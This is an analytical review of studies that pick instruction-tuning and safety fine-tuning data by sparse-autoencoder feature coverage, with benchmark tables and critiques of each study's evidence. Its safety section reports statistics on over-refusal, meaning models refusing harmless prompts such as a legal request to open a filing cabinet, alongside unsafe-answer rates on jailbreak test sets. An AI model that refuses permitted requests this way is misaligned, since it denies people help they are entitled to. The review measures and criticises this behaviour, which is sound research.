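Yang, Nie and colleagues presented a poster at an ICML 2025 workshop with the first results for instruction data selected by SAE coverage. The most thorough test since then is the H-MSAE study by Cui and colleagues, which has many of the controls that the first study lacked.

### Small subsets of Alpaca and WizardLM

Yang, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 examples from either Alpaca or a 70,000-example WizardLM set. A language model had rewritten the WizardLM instructions to make them more complex. The table gives the strictest IFEval scores.

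| Selection method | Alpaca 1,000 | Alpaca 3,000 | Alpaca 5,000 | WizardLM 1,000 | WizardLM 3,000 | WizardLM 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-GreedSelect | 26.80 | 29.76 | 26.99 | 24.77 | 34.75 | 31.98 |
| SAE-SimScale | 23.48 | 28.84 | 29.02 | 25.80 | 29.76 | 33.46 |
| #InsTag (tags) | 20.70 | 22.37 | None | 25.51 | 30.87 | 32.72 |
| Repr Filter (embeddings) | 21.63 | 23.11 | 27.17 | 24.95 | 28.47 | 30.50 |
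| Longest instructions | 18.30 | 30.31 | 27.36 | 23.48 | 28.28 | 31.61 |
| Longest responses | 19.41 | 21.81 | 21.99 | 22.37 | 24.95 | 27.54 |

The SAE methods clearly lead in two of the six columns. With 1,000 Alpaca examples, SAE-GreedSelect beats the embedding filter by 5.2 points, and with 3,000 WizardLM examples it beats #InsTag by 3.9. In the other four columns, the better SAE method's score ranges from 0.6 points below the best rival's to 1.7 above it. Even the largest lead is only about the size needed for statistical significance.

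Choosing the longest instructions is the most informative baseline, because both SAE algorithms also go through the pool from longest instruction to shortest. SAE-GreedSelect beats it by 8.5 points in one column and 6.5 in another, but the two methods are within 1.3 points in the remaining four, so SAE-GreedSelect's average lead of 2.6 points comes almost entirely from two training runs.

The score of 26.80 with 1,000 Alpaca examples is doubtful, because it appears as 24.21 in the paper's comparison of SAEs. The lower score would halve the lead over the embedding filter. The two tables differ more on IFEval's most lenient measure, which counts individual instructions and forgives small formatting differences. The score there is 37.53 in one table and 44.89 in the other. With 3,000 examples, the tables agree exactly on all four measures. The 1,000-example figures may come from two training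 runs, or one of them may be a mistake.

The ranking also changes with the model. On Gemma-2-9B, SAE-SimScale beats selecting the longest instructions by 2.6 to 4.8 points across the three budgets, while SAE-GreedSelect scores between 0.7 points below and 2.4 points above that baseline. On Llama 2 7B, neither method has a clear lead until 5,000 examples, where SAE-GreedSelect is 2.6 points ahead. The only baselines in these two comparisons are the length baselines.

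None of the paper's tables, including those in the appendix, reports scores for a random subset, so the results can't show whether SAE selection improves on random selection. The amount of training varies with the size of the subset, so only scores in the same column are comparable. All the subsets scored below the full pools, which scored 36.23 for Alpaca and 35.49 for WizardLM, though SAE-GreedSelect came within a point on WizardLM with 3,000 examples.

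The paper's text and its main table are inconsistent about which method did best. Yang, Nie and colleagues write that SAE-SimScale scored 50.96 on the most lenient measure with 3,000 WizardLM examples, well above #InsTag's 46.16. In the table, 50.96 is SAE-GreedSelect's score, and SAE-SimScale's is 44.24, below #InsTag's. They also call SAE-SimScale the best method overall, but on Llama 2 13B its strict scores average 28.4, against 29.2 for SAE-GreedSelect.

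### AlpacaEval and knowledge tests

The most striking result in the paper is on AlpacaEval 2.0, for models trained on 5,000 WizardLM examples:

| Selection method | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-GreedSelect | 19.61% | 22.81% |
| Longest responses | 5.86% | 7.04% |
| Repr Filter | 4.91% | 9.55% |
| #InsTag | 3.42% | 6.08% |

SAE-GreedSelect's win rate is also higher than the public leaderboard's figures for WizardLM-70B (14.38%) and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo (9.18%). The standard error on 805 questions is about 1.4 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the lead. But on IFEval, the same selection scored slightly below #InsTag. The unusually high win rate comes from a single training run, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

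Yang, Nie and colleagues also compared models' answers in pairs, with GPT-4o as the judge on all 805 questions and human volunteers on 200 of them. Both GPT-4o and the volunteers preferred the models trained on SAE-selected Alpaca data. For GPT-4o, the researchers first cut both answers to the same length, because they had noticed that length affected its scores. This prevents GPT-4o from favoring an answer for being longer, but leaves some answers unfinished.

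The paper describes the differences between selection methods on five tests of knowledge and reasoning as marginal. They are marginal on MMLU, where the models trained on 1,000 Alpaca examples all scored between 53.2 and 54.5, but larger on the mathematics test GSM8K, where the embedding filter scored 11.75, SAE-GreedSelect 18.27, and selecting the longest responses 21.38. Three scores on ARC, a science test, are near 80, while the others are around 50. All three, including the one for SAE-GreedSelect, are probably errors.

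### H-MSAE on six models

Cui and colleagues tested H-MSAE, which combines feature coverage with quality weights and length quotas, on a much larger data budget. They selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3 and fine-tuned six models, including three sizes of the Qwen3 base model. They retrained the models for every method, including the random baseline, using the same recipe of three passes through the data. The table gives the overall averages.

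| Selection method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MSAE | 46.31 | 58.18 | 61.61 | 51.83 | 51.28 | 61.93 |
| MIG (tags and quality) | 45.32 | 57.39 | 60.63 | 50.79 | 51.21 | 59.98 |
| QDIT (embeddings) | 45.02 | 56.84 | 60.39 | 51.56 | 50.31 | 60.23 |
| DEITA (quality and complexity) | 44.10 | 55.18 | 57.72 | 50.21 | 48.38 | 58.83 |
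| #InsTag (tags) | 43.80 | 57.06 | 58.82 | 49.87 | 49.49 | 59.56 |
| Random | 43.33 | 55.54 | 57.33 | 50.31 | 49.13 | 58.58 |
| Full pool | 44.68 | 57.15 | 56.51 | 53.59 | 49.91 | 58.32 |

H-MSAE has the highest average of any 50,000-example subset on all six models. Its lead over random selection ranges from 1.5 to 4.3 points.

H-MSAE's largest lead, on Qwen3 8B, is partly due to an unusually weak random baseline. The model trained on the random subset had a low MMLU score and scored 70.43 on GSM8K, while the models trained on the other subsets all scored at least 80 on GSM8K. If it had scored 78 on MMLU and 82 on GSM8K, which would be typical of the other subsets, its average would be about 59.2 and H-MSAE's lead would be 2.4 points, similar to its leads on the two smaller Qwen models.

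Half of the overall average comes from six tests with checkable answers, such as GSM8K and IFEval. The other half comes from three tests of open-ended conversation, where a language model called CompassJudger judges the answers. H-MSAE's lead over random selection looks quite different on the two halves:

| Model | Checkable tests | IFEval alone | Judged tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +1.7 | +1.1 | +4.3 |
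| Qwen3 4B | +1.0 | +2.2 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | +4.5 | +1.9 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.5 | +1.3 | +4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.5 | +3.3 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 8B Instruct | +0.8 | +0.7 | +5.9 |

Most of the advantage is on the judged tests. On Llama and Mistral, the random subset did better on the checkable tests overall. H-MSAE still scored higher on IFEval for all six models, by 1.8 points on average. However, the models probably all trained on the same two subsets, so an unlucky random draw would have affected every comparison.

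### How much of the lead comes from coverage

The data H-MSAE selects differs from randomly selected data in length and quality as well as coverage. Cui and colleagues ran enough variants on Qwen3 4B to roughly separate the effects of these three factors. The table gives averages over three training seeds, except for the ordinary random subset, which had one run.

| Selection on Qwen3 4B | Overall average |
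|---|---|
| Random | 55.54 |
| Random with H-MSAE's length quotas | 56.64 ± 0.66 |
| Highest quality scores within the same quotas | 58.14 ± 0.43 |
| H-MSAE with only its most detailed features | 57.54 ± 0.18 |
| H-MSAE with all three levels but no parent links | 58.71 ± 0.20 |
| H-MSAE | 58.86 ± 0.13 |

H-MSAE beats ordinary random selection by 3.3 points. Length quotas account for 1.1 points of that lead, quality scores for 1.5, and feature coverage for the remaining 0.7. The gain from feature coverage isn't statistically significant with only three runs per group (a standard t-test gives a p-value of roughly 0.1).

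Length matters most on the judged conversation tests. Adding length quotas raised random selection's score from 34.73 to 38.22, while H-MSAE scored 40.11, so giving the random subset a similar length distribution removes about two-thirds of H-MSAE's advantage. On the checkable tests, the quotas didn't help random selection, and H-MSAE led it by 2.6 points.

The variant with only detailed features scored 0.6 points below selection by quality alone, which counts against the idea that finer coverage is better, although the difference is small enough to be noise. Adding the broader features raised the average by 1.2 points. The links between broad and detailed features, which give H-MSAE its hierarchy, added only 0.15 points on this model and 0.23 on Qwen3 8B. Most of the SAE's benefit seems to come from spreading examples over broad topics as well as narrow ones.

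An ablation on Qwen3 1.7B removes the parts in a different order, which makes coverage look more important:

| Variant of H-MSAE | Overall average |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 46.79 |
| Without length quotas | 45.70 |
| Without quality weights | 45.35 |
| Without either | 45.07 |

Quality weights and length quotas together add 1.7 points. Separately, quality weights add 0.6 and length quotas add 0.3, both within the variation between training runs. They probably work better together because the quotas offset the quality scorer's bias toward short conversations.

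The last row comes closest to testing coverage alone. Its score is 1.7 points above the random subset's 43.33 in the main results, but the ablation used a different protocol, with a fixed 256 training steps and no random baseline of its own. The complete method scored 46.79 under this protocol and averaged 46.29 under the main one. If coverage alone gained the same 0.5 points from the change of protocol, it would be about 1.2 points better than random selection.

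The estimates of 0.7 points when coverage comes last and 1.2 when it comes first are compatible. Quality, length and coverage overlap, so whichever comes first is credited with the benefits they share. The two estimates also come from models of different sizes.

Direct measurements of the subsets also suggest that quality plays a large part. The table uses effective rank as the measure of diversity.

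| Subset | Effective rank | Average quality score | Result on Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-MSAE | 158.15 | 4.99 | 58.18 |
| MIG | 149.13 | 4.60 | 57.39 |
| #InsTag | 154.10 | 4.05 | 57.06 |
| Random | 156.07 | 3.85 | 55.54 |
| DEITA | 150.12 | 3.78 | 55.18 |

The random subset is nearly as diverse as H-MSAE's by this measure and more diverse than the other three. MIG's subset is the least diverse, yet the model trained on it was second best. The five subsets' quality scores follow the same order as their results on this model. Five subsets are too few to establish a cause, and effective rank may miss rare topics, which add little to the overall spread. But the good subsets' advantage over the random one clearly doesn't come from greater diversity of this kind.

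### Random selection

H-MSAE as a whole beats random selection fairly convincingly. Even with matched lengths, it leads by 2.2 points on Qwen3 4B, more than five times the standard error from the training runs. In a separate test on Qwen3 1.7B, it also beat random selection with 10,000, 20,000 and 100,000 examples. Coverage methods in general don't share this advantage.

Cui and colleagues also ran SAE-GreedSelect and SAE-SimScale on Tulu 3, the comparison missing from the first paper. Here the SAE scores are averages over three seeds.

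| Selection method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-GreedSelect | 44.03 | 55.74 |
| SAE-SimScale | 43.56 | 56.45 |
| Random | 43.33 | 55.54 |
| Random with length quotas | Not tested | 56.64 |

Both methods score less than a point above random selection, and neither beats random selection with length quotas. On the judged tests, SAE-GreedSelect scores only about two points above random selection, whereas the original paper reported a much larger lead on AlpacaEval. This isn't an exact replication, since the models, pool and budget all differ. Coverage might help more with 1,000 examples, because a random draw of that size misses more topics, but nobody has published that comparison for these two methods.

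Selecting for coverage without an SAE has produced similarly modest results. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) divide a pool's embeddings into as many clusters as the subset has examples, then take one random example from each. On three question-answering datasets, this did about as well as random selection. On a 50,000-example sample of Tulu 3, with OLMo 2 7B, it beat random selection by an average of 0.7 points over three tests and five subset sizes. With 5% of the data, however, it scored 1.4 points higher on MMLU but 4.7 points lower on the programming test HumanEval.

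Pandia and colleagues argue that random selection is hard to beat because it already covers the data well. They grouped each pool into clusters and measured how much each subset's cluster proportions differed from the pool's. Random subsets always differed least, and across methods and subset sizes, subsets that differed more tended to have lower accuracy (correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). This measure favours random selection, since a random draw reproduces the pool's proportions on average. A subset that deliberately included more rare topics would score worse, even if those examples were useful.

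The largest gains from coverage are in models that process images as well as text. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe MASS in *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage*. The method groups similar inputs, then selects for SAE features and quality within each group. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10% of Vision-Flan's 186,000 examples and expressed its performance as a percentage of its performance when trained on the full set. Random selection reached 95.3%, MASS without quality scores reached 100.0%, and the complete method reached 102.1%. Coverage accounts for most of the gain over random selection, unlike in the H-MSAE results.

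The benefit depends on the model, though. When Sun and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version on the same share of the data, MASS beat random selection by only 0.8 points, 93.1% to 92.3%. Both scored well below training on the full set.

Swift and Psounis tested feature diversity more narrowly. Their method selects 100 examples that strongly express five features, four of them prominent and one chosen at random to add variety. On the small model SmolLM3 3B, using the random feature instead of a fifth prominent one raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 1.96% to 2.24%, a difference of less than one question in 300. The labels available for the other features, such as "possessive 's" and "numbers after quotes", give little reason to think those features describe useful skills. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard benchmarks, the method scored 0.4 points higher than random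 selection for Qwen and 0.4 lower for Llama.

### Embeddings

SAE methods usually beat embedding methods by a small margin. H-MSAE scored 0.3 to 1.7 points higher than QDIT on all six models, but each comparison used only one training run per method. With 5% of Vision-Flan, the smallest budget, MASS reached 99.50% of the performance from training on the full dataset. The closest embedding method, SemDeDup, which removes examples with nearly identical embeddings, reached 99.45%.

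Ma, Shang and colleagues also compared SAE features with embeddings when testing MONA. With 5% of OpenHermes, SAE features beat the best embedding method by 1.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.6 on OLMo 7B and 0.8 on Llama 2 13B. Part of this gain may come from MONA's similarity measure, since their SAE features worked less well with the more common cosine similarity. MONA also selects for similarity to a known task, so the experiment doesn't show that SAE features measure diversity better.

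None of these studies compares embeddings and SAE features using the same coverage objective, quality scores and length quotas, so the small leads could come from other parts of the method.

### Tags

The comparison with MIG is the best replicated. Over three training seeds, H-MSAE led MIG by an average of 1.05 points on Qwen3 1.7B, 1.56 on 4B, 0.62 on 8B and 0.87 on Mistral. The lead was at least four times its standard error on the three Qwen models and about twice its standard error on Mistral.

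Some of the lead comes from H-MSAE's longer examples. When Cui and colleagues gave both methods the same number of supervised tokens on Qwen3 4B, the lead fell from 1.56 to 1.07 points. They also report leads over MIG of 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 1.7 on another pool, Xsota. For those tests, they changed the quotas to favour long examples more strongly and didn't include a random baseline.

In the main results, MIG scored higher than H-MSAE on IFEval for four of the six models, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Over three seeds on Qwen3 8B, MIG was also slightly ahead on the checkable tests as a whole, 80.84 to 80.65. H-MSAE has therefore shown a reliable advantage in the overall average, mostly from judged conversation tests, but not in following precise instructions.

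H-MSAE's lead over #InsTag is wider, at 1.1 to 2.8 points in single runs. But #InsTag, unlike H-MSAE, doesn't use quality scores, so this lead is weak evidence that SAE features are better than tags. SAE-GreedSelect doesn't use them either, and in the original tests neither it nor #InsTag was consistently ahead on WizardLM.

### Quality scores

H-MSAE beats DEITA on every model, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. DEITA also uses complexity scores and a similarity filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality selection. Although the two methods use the same quality scorer, DEITA's subset had a lower average quality score than the random subset.

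Selecting the highest-quality examples within H-MSAE's length quotas is a much stronger baseline, and it came within 0.7 points of the complete method on Qwen3 4B. Coverage therefore probably adds something to a good quality score, but the evidence comes from one model and three runs. Without quality weights, H-MSAE scored 60.54 on Qwen3 8B, almost the same as MIG's 60.63, and took less than half as long as the complete method. This makes coverage without quality weights a reasonable choice when scoring the whole pool would take too long.

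### The full pool

Training on the 50,000 examples selected by H-MSAE gave a higher overall average than training on the full pool of 939,000 for five of the six models. For the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, the full pool led by 1.8 points. The result for Mistral is doubtful because the model trained on the full pool scored only 35.25 on ARC, while the models trained on subsets all scored above 72. With a typical ARC score, the full pool would have led by about two points.

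On both versions of Qwen3 8B, even the random subset beat the full pool, so H-MSAE's success there partly reflects a benefit of training on less data. Qwen3 1.7B and 4B were the only models where H-MSAE clearly beat the full pool, by 1.6 and 1.0 points, while random selection did not.

On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the full pool beat H-MSAE on four of the six models. The margin was 3.9 points on both Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, 5.4 on Mistral and 11.6 on Llama. A developer who mainly needs a model to follow exact requirements may therefore still do better with all the data, though that means training on nearly 19 times as many examples.

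## Results for safety and refusal

Instruction-following tests mostly reward a model for doing what the user asks. Safety training must also teach the model when to refuse, and it can fail by leaving the model willing to answer harmful requests or by making it refuse harmless ones. Two studies have used SAE coverage to build safety data, fine-tuned models on it and measured both errors. Li, Yu and colleagues mainly selected existing prompts, while the Qwen team wrote new ones.

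### Two errors in one score

Let $u$ be the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, and $r$ the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. If a test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the model's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{u + r}{2}$$

A model that answers 40% of harmful prompts and refuses no harmless ones has the same 80% accuracy as a model that answers no harmful prompts and refuses 40% of harmless ones. Accuracy can also rise when one of these error rates increases, as long as the other falls by more.

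*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (−0.03). The table gives four of the paper's results on OR-Bench, a test that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
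| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Qwen does well on both over-refusal and unsafe answers, and Airavata does badly on both, so a model can reduce one error without increasing the other. Al Hasan and Biswas also had two language models judge the responses. The over-refusal rates from the two judges were very similar, but the unsafe-answer rates differed substantially, so small differences in unsafe-answer rates need extra caution.

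Within a single model, however, training on refusals alone does tend to reduce one error and increase the other. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model learns to associate refusal with everything in a harmful prompt, including the harmless parts. For example, they took a request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents, and had GPT-4o rewrite it as a request to open the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of the rewritten prompts, but after training on refusals alone it refused all of them.

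The researchers then added harmless examples to the training data. The model refused 99.9% of a hard set of borderline prompts with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, but 59.2% with only 248 examples made from the rewritten harmful prompts. The share of harmful prompts it answered on the SorryBench test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. A few well-matched harmless examples can therefore greatly reduce over-refusal without an SAE, though they make the model somewhat less safe.

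### Five ways to choose 1,200 safety examples

Li, Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of coverage-based selection for safety. They started with a Llama-3.1-8B model that had been fine-tuned on Alpaca to follow instructions but had no safety training. They then trained it on 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, a set of 26,311 harmful prompts paired with safe responses.

They chose the examples in five ways: at random, to minimise coverage, by k-means clustering of embeddings, by plain greedy selection, and by greedy selection of the most new features per word. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on six sets of harmful prompts, and their unweighted mean. The "direct" prompts ask for something harmful without a jailbreak.

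| Selection | HarmEval | S-Eval, direct | SALAD-Bench, direct | S-Eval, jailbreak | SALAD-Bench, jailbreak | Jailbreak-Distillation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.73 | 8.02 | 3.49 | 24.34 | 19.68 | 21.29 | 13.1 |
| Low coverage | 2.00 | 6.82 | 2.27 | 26.36 | 21.76 | 20.00 | 13.2 |
| k-means | 1.64 | 7.46 | 2.70 | 24.41 | 17.76 | 19.35 | 12.2 |
| Plain greedy | 5.82 | 9.25 | 4.41 | 16.91 | 11.78 | 17.42 | 10.9 |
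| Per-word greedy | 0.55 | 6.35 | 2.23 | 17.31 | 10.02 | 16.77 | 8.9 |

Per-word greedy selection has the lowest rate on five of the six sets, and its mean is about a third lower than that of random selection. Plain greedy selection also has a lower mean than random selection, but only because it does better on jailbreaks. It does worse than random selection on HarmEval and both sets of direct prompts. This fits the concern of Li, Yu and colleagues that plain greedy selection favours long prompts over short, direct questions.

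The low-coverage subset did about as well as the random subset, with lower unsafe rates on three sets of prompts and higher rates on the other three. This is harder to reconcile with the researchers' argument, since they cite the low-coverage subset's poor results as evidence that coverage is a valid measure of diversity. If broad coverage were the main reason for safer behaviour, deliberately reducing it should have clearly raised unsafe rates. The paper doesn't give the subset's coverage or prompt lengths. Minimising coverage probably favours short prompts, which may have helped on the direct questions and hidden part of the harm from low coverage.

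The pool may also have made random selection unusually strong. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, built it for variety, using many fictional personas to write the prompts and filtering out near-duplicates. They found that the prompts were spread more evenly across 100 categories of harmful intent than those in six other safety datasets. A random draw from this pool is already quite varied, so selecting for coverage might help more in a repetitive pool.

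**How certain are the differences?** The rates on SALAD-Bench's jailbreaks are consistent with 5,000 test prompts. With that many, the gap of 9.7 points between random and per-word selection is far too large to come from the choice of prompts. Jailbreak-Distillation appears to have only 155 prompts, and the gap there is seven responses.

The larger uncertainty is whether another subset or training run would give the same result. Li, Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but another of their experiments suggests how much the results can vary. They rebuilt their final dataset using an SAE with extra training on safety text, and 914 of its 2,400 examples stayed the same. On Qwen3.5-9B, the unsafe rate fell from 26.2% to 18.5% on S-Eval's jailbreaks and from 8.0% to 2.7% on SALAD-Bench's. On Llama, it fell from 12.5% to 10.7% on S-Eval's and stayed at about 3% on SALAD-Bench's.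 The new SAE may have found better jailbreak examples, as the researchers suggest. But changing part of the data moved jailbreak scores by 5 to 8 points on one model and by less than 2 on the other, so a single subset per method is weak evidence for a gap of 7 to 10 points.

The training settings may have enlarged the gaps too. The researchers searched 108 combinations of settings and chose one partly because it "clearly highlights the differences in the data". They scored the combinations on S-Eval, SALAD-Bench and a test of over-refusal, which include four of the six test sets in the table. This doesn't obviously favor per-word selection, because the search used training examples from a different dataset, WildJailbreak. But the chosen learning rate was only a tenth of the one in their main experiments, where 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Core lowered the mean unsafe rate to 3.1%, well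 below every result in the table. With more examples and a higher learning rate, better selection may have little left to improve.

The comparison of the five methods doesn't include over-refusal, so a model that refused every request could have scored a perfect zero.

Two other results in the paper help fill this gap. For both, the researchers trained the same Llama model with the same settings on 2,400 safety examples from the TRIDENT-Edge pool.

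| Selection of 2,400 examples | Mean unsafe rate | Mean over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per-word greedy | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Random | 2.3% | 52.0% |

Coverage-based selection made almost no difference to the unsafe rate, and the model refused slightly more harmless prompts. These are single runs, so the increase in refusals may be due to chance. But this is the only comparison in the paper that measures both kinds of error while changing only how the safety examples were selected, and it shows no advantage for coverage.

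### The complete LIS dataset

The study's main product is a dataset called LIS (Less is Safer). Half of its 2,400 examples are harmful prompts selected from TRIDENT-Edge by coverage. The other half are harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse.

To make the harmless half, Li, Yu and colleagues used coverage to choose 1,200 prompts from OR-Bench. A language model rewrote each prompt to sound riskier until a safety classifier flagged it. A second model checked whether the prompt was still harmless and, if it wasn't, sent it back for another rewrite.

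One original prompt was about drafting a strongly worded message to a public figure. The checking model rejected the first rewrite, about how to track an official's private schedule, as stalking. It accepted the next, about how to follow the official's public appearances to voice disapproval. The training response suggests official websites and local news, and warns against harassment. A professional annotator reviewed 200 of the finished prompts and judged 91% of them suitable.

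To combine the two errors into one score, the researchers use

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-u)(1-r)}{(1-u)+(1-r)}$$

where $u$ is the mean unsafe rate on the six sets of harmful prompts and $r$ is the mean over-refusal rate on five sets of harmless ones. They call $1-u$ recall and $1-r$ precision, although precision normally means the share of refusals that were justified. Like accuracy, this score stays the same if the two error rates swap places.

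The next table gives $u$, $r$ and $F_1$ as percentages for models trained on LIS, on random subsets of three other datasets, and on those datasets in full.

| Training data | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: F1 | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 82.32 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 87.09 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 64.34 | 5.1 | 35.4 | 76.91 |
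| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 67.84 | 4.2 | 35.3 | 77.25 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 71.46 | 10.2 | 33.2 | 76.63 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 66.96 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 73.95 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 65.48 | 3.9 | 37.4 | 75.83 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.7 | 28.5 | 79.38 | 10.1 | 28.5 | 79.67 |

LIS has the best F1 on both models, but its advantage over the TRIDENT datasets comes entirely from causing fewer refusals of harmless prompts. Its unsafe rate is higher than that of every TRIDENT subset and full set, and about twice that of the random TRIDENT-Edge subset. This trade-off might suit a general assistant but not a service that handles requests about dangerous chemicals.

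The fall in refusals comes mainly from the half of LIS that consists of harmless prompts. The researchers tested each half on Llama by expanding it to 2,400 examples and training on it alone:

| Training data | Unsafe | Over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 56.5% | 60.26 |
| Harmless prompts only | 27.4% | 18.1% | 76.96 |
| Both (LIS) | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.32 |

TRIDENT has no harmless prompts. LIS would probably have a higher F1 even if its harmful prompts were chosen at random, since its harmless half alone scores higher than any TRIDENT dataset. Harmless examples also helped in a smaller experiment. Adding 1,200 of them to 1,200 harmful ones cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4% on validation prompts from the same sources as the training data, while raising the unsafe rate only from 0.85% to 1.10%.

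The amount of safety data mattered much less. In the same series of tests, tripling the number of harmful examples from 600 to 1,800 raised over-refusal only from 11.4% to 12.2%. On Llama, training on all of TRIDENT-Edge caused slightly fewer refusals than training on 2,400 random examples from it.

WildJailbreak is a fairer comparison because it also includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. LIS has lower rates of both errors on both models, even when compared with the full WildJailbreak set. But on Llama, its lower over-refusal rate depends on one test, FalseReject, where the model trained on LIS refused 10.5% of prompts and the one trained on all of WildJailbreak refused 48.7%. On the other four tests, the average over-refusal rate was 32.0% for LIS and 23.5% for WildJailbreak. Without FalseReject, WildJailbreak would have the higher F1, at about 82.4 to 79.5.

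Li, Yu and colleagues modelled their method for writing harmless prompts on FalseReject. The training responses answer the safe part of a request and decline the rest, which counts as correct on FalseReject. On Qwen, LIS has the lower over-refusal rate even without FalseReject.

LIS also differs from WildJailbreak in who wrote its responses and how difficult its harmless prompts are. The paper does not report two runs that could measure what coverage adds. One would keep the same 1,200 harmless examples and replace the harmful half with random prompts from TRIDENT-Edge. The other would keep the harmful half and start the rewriting from random OR-Bench prompts.

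Fine-tuning on LIS slightly reduced the general ability of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its scores fell by 1.6 to 2.1 points on MMLU, GSM8K and MATH-500 and rose by 0.6 on a science test. Training on TRIDENT-Edge gave slightly lower scores than training on LIS on all four tests.

### Does the list of target features matter?

Li, Yu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of target features affects the result. They built one version of LIS with their own log-odds list and another with a list that a language model chose from feature descriptions.

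| Target features | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: F1 | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.32 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 87.09 |
| Language model's labels | 4.4% | 39.1% | 74.41 | 8.9% | 18.8% | 85.88 |

The unsafe rates are close, and nearly all the difference is in over-refusal. The researchers suggest that labels based on the word "safety" work well for choosing harmful prompts but badly for harmless ones, which activate different features. The log-odds method can adapt because it makes a separate list for each half of the dataset. But its advantage is only 1.2 points on Qwen, compared with 7.9 on Llama. Changing the SAE lowered Llama's F1 by 2.9 points and raised Qwen's by 0.9, so the result on Qwen could easily be noise.

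The log-odds list of safety features is also very broad. TRIDENT-Edge activates 77,291 features, and 54,390 of them (70%) are on the list. Only 8,718 features on the language model's list fire on the same pool. Selecting with the log-odds list is therefore closer to covering every feature in the pool than the term "safety features" suggests.

The broad list contains 86% of the features on the narrow list, which helps explain why prompts selected with it covered 91.7% of the narrow list, compared with 70.8% for random prompts. In the 2,400-example comparison, coverage-based selection did not clearly improve behaviour over random selection.

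### Qwen-Scope's fine-tuning test

To test examples written for specific features, the Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Alpaca examples, 4,000 real safety examples from WildJailbreak, and 4,000 synthetic safety examples. In one version the synthetic examples were general safety data, and in the other they came from the team's feature-guided method. Accuracy was 72.00% with the general examples and 77.75% with the feature-guided ones.

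The team tested the models on prompts from WildJailbreak but didn't state how many. The dataset's evaluation set has 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, according to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced it. Every error rate in the Qwen team's results is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests that they used 200 prompts of each kind. On that assumption, the results are:

| Measure | Unguided | Feature-guided | Change (points) | Standard error (points) |
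|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered | 20.0% (40) | 24.0% (48) | +4.0 | 4.1 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 36.0% (72) | 20.5% (41) | −15.5 | 4.4 |
| Accuracy | 72.00% | 77.75% | +5.75 | 3.0 |

These standard errors treat the two sets of results as independent, and a paired test would probably give smaller ones.

The whole gain in accuracy comes from a drop in refusals, which is 3.5 times its standard error and so too large to attribute to the choice of test prompts. Attack success, the share of harmful prompts that the model answered, rose by eight prompts, which is within the range of chance. The 95% interval runs from about 4 points better to 12 points worse. The evidence supports a more helpful model whose resistance to harmful requests stayed about the same or got somewhat worse, although the Qwen team describes the result as improved safety.

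Training runs add more uncertainty. The team also trained models with different amounts of real safety data and no synthetic examples:

| Real safety examples | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 40,000 | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% |
| 120,000 | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 200,000 | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50% |

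Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 8.5 points between 8,000 and 40,000 examples and then fell by 21.5 points between 40,000 and 120,000. No obvious trend explains both changes, so over-refusal may vary a lot from one run to another. If it does, the standard error understates the uncertainty in a 15.5-point difference between two single runs.

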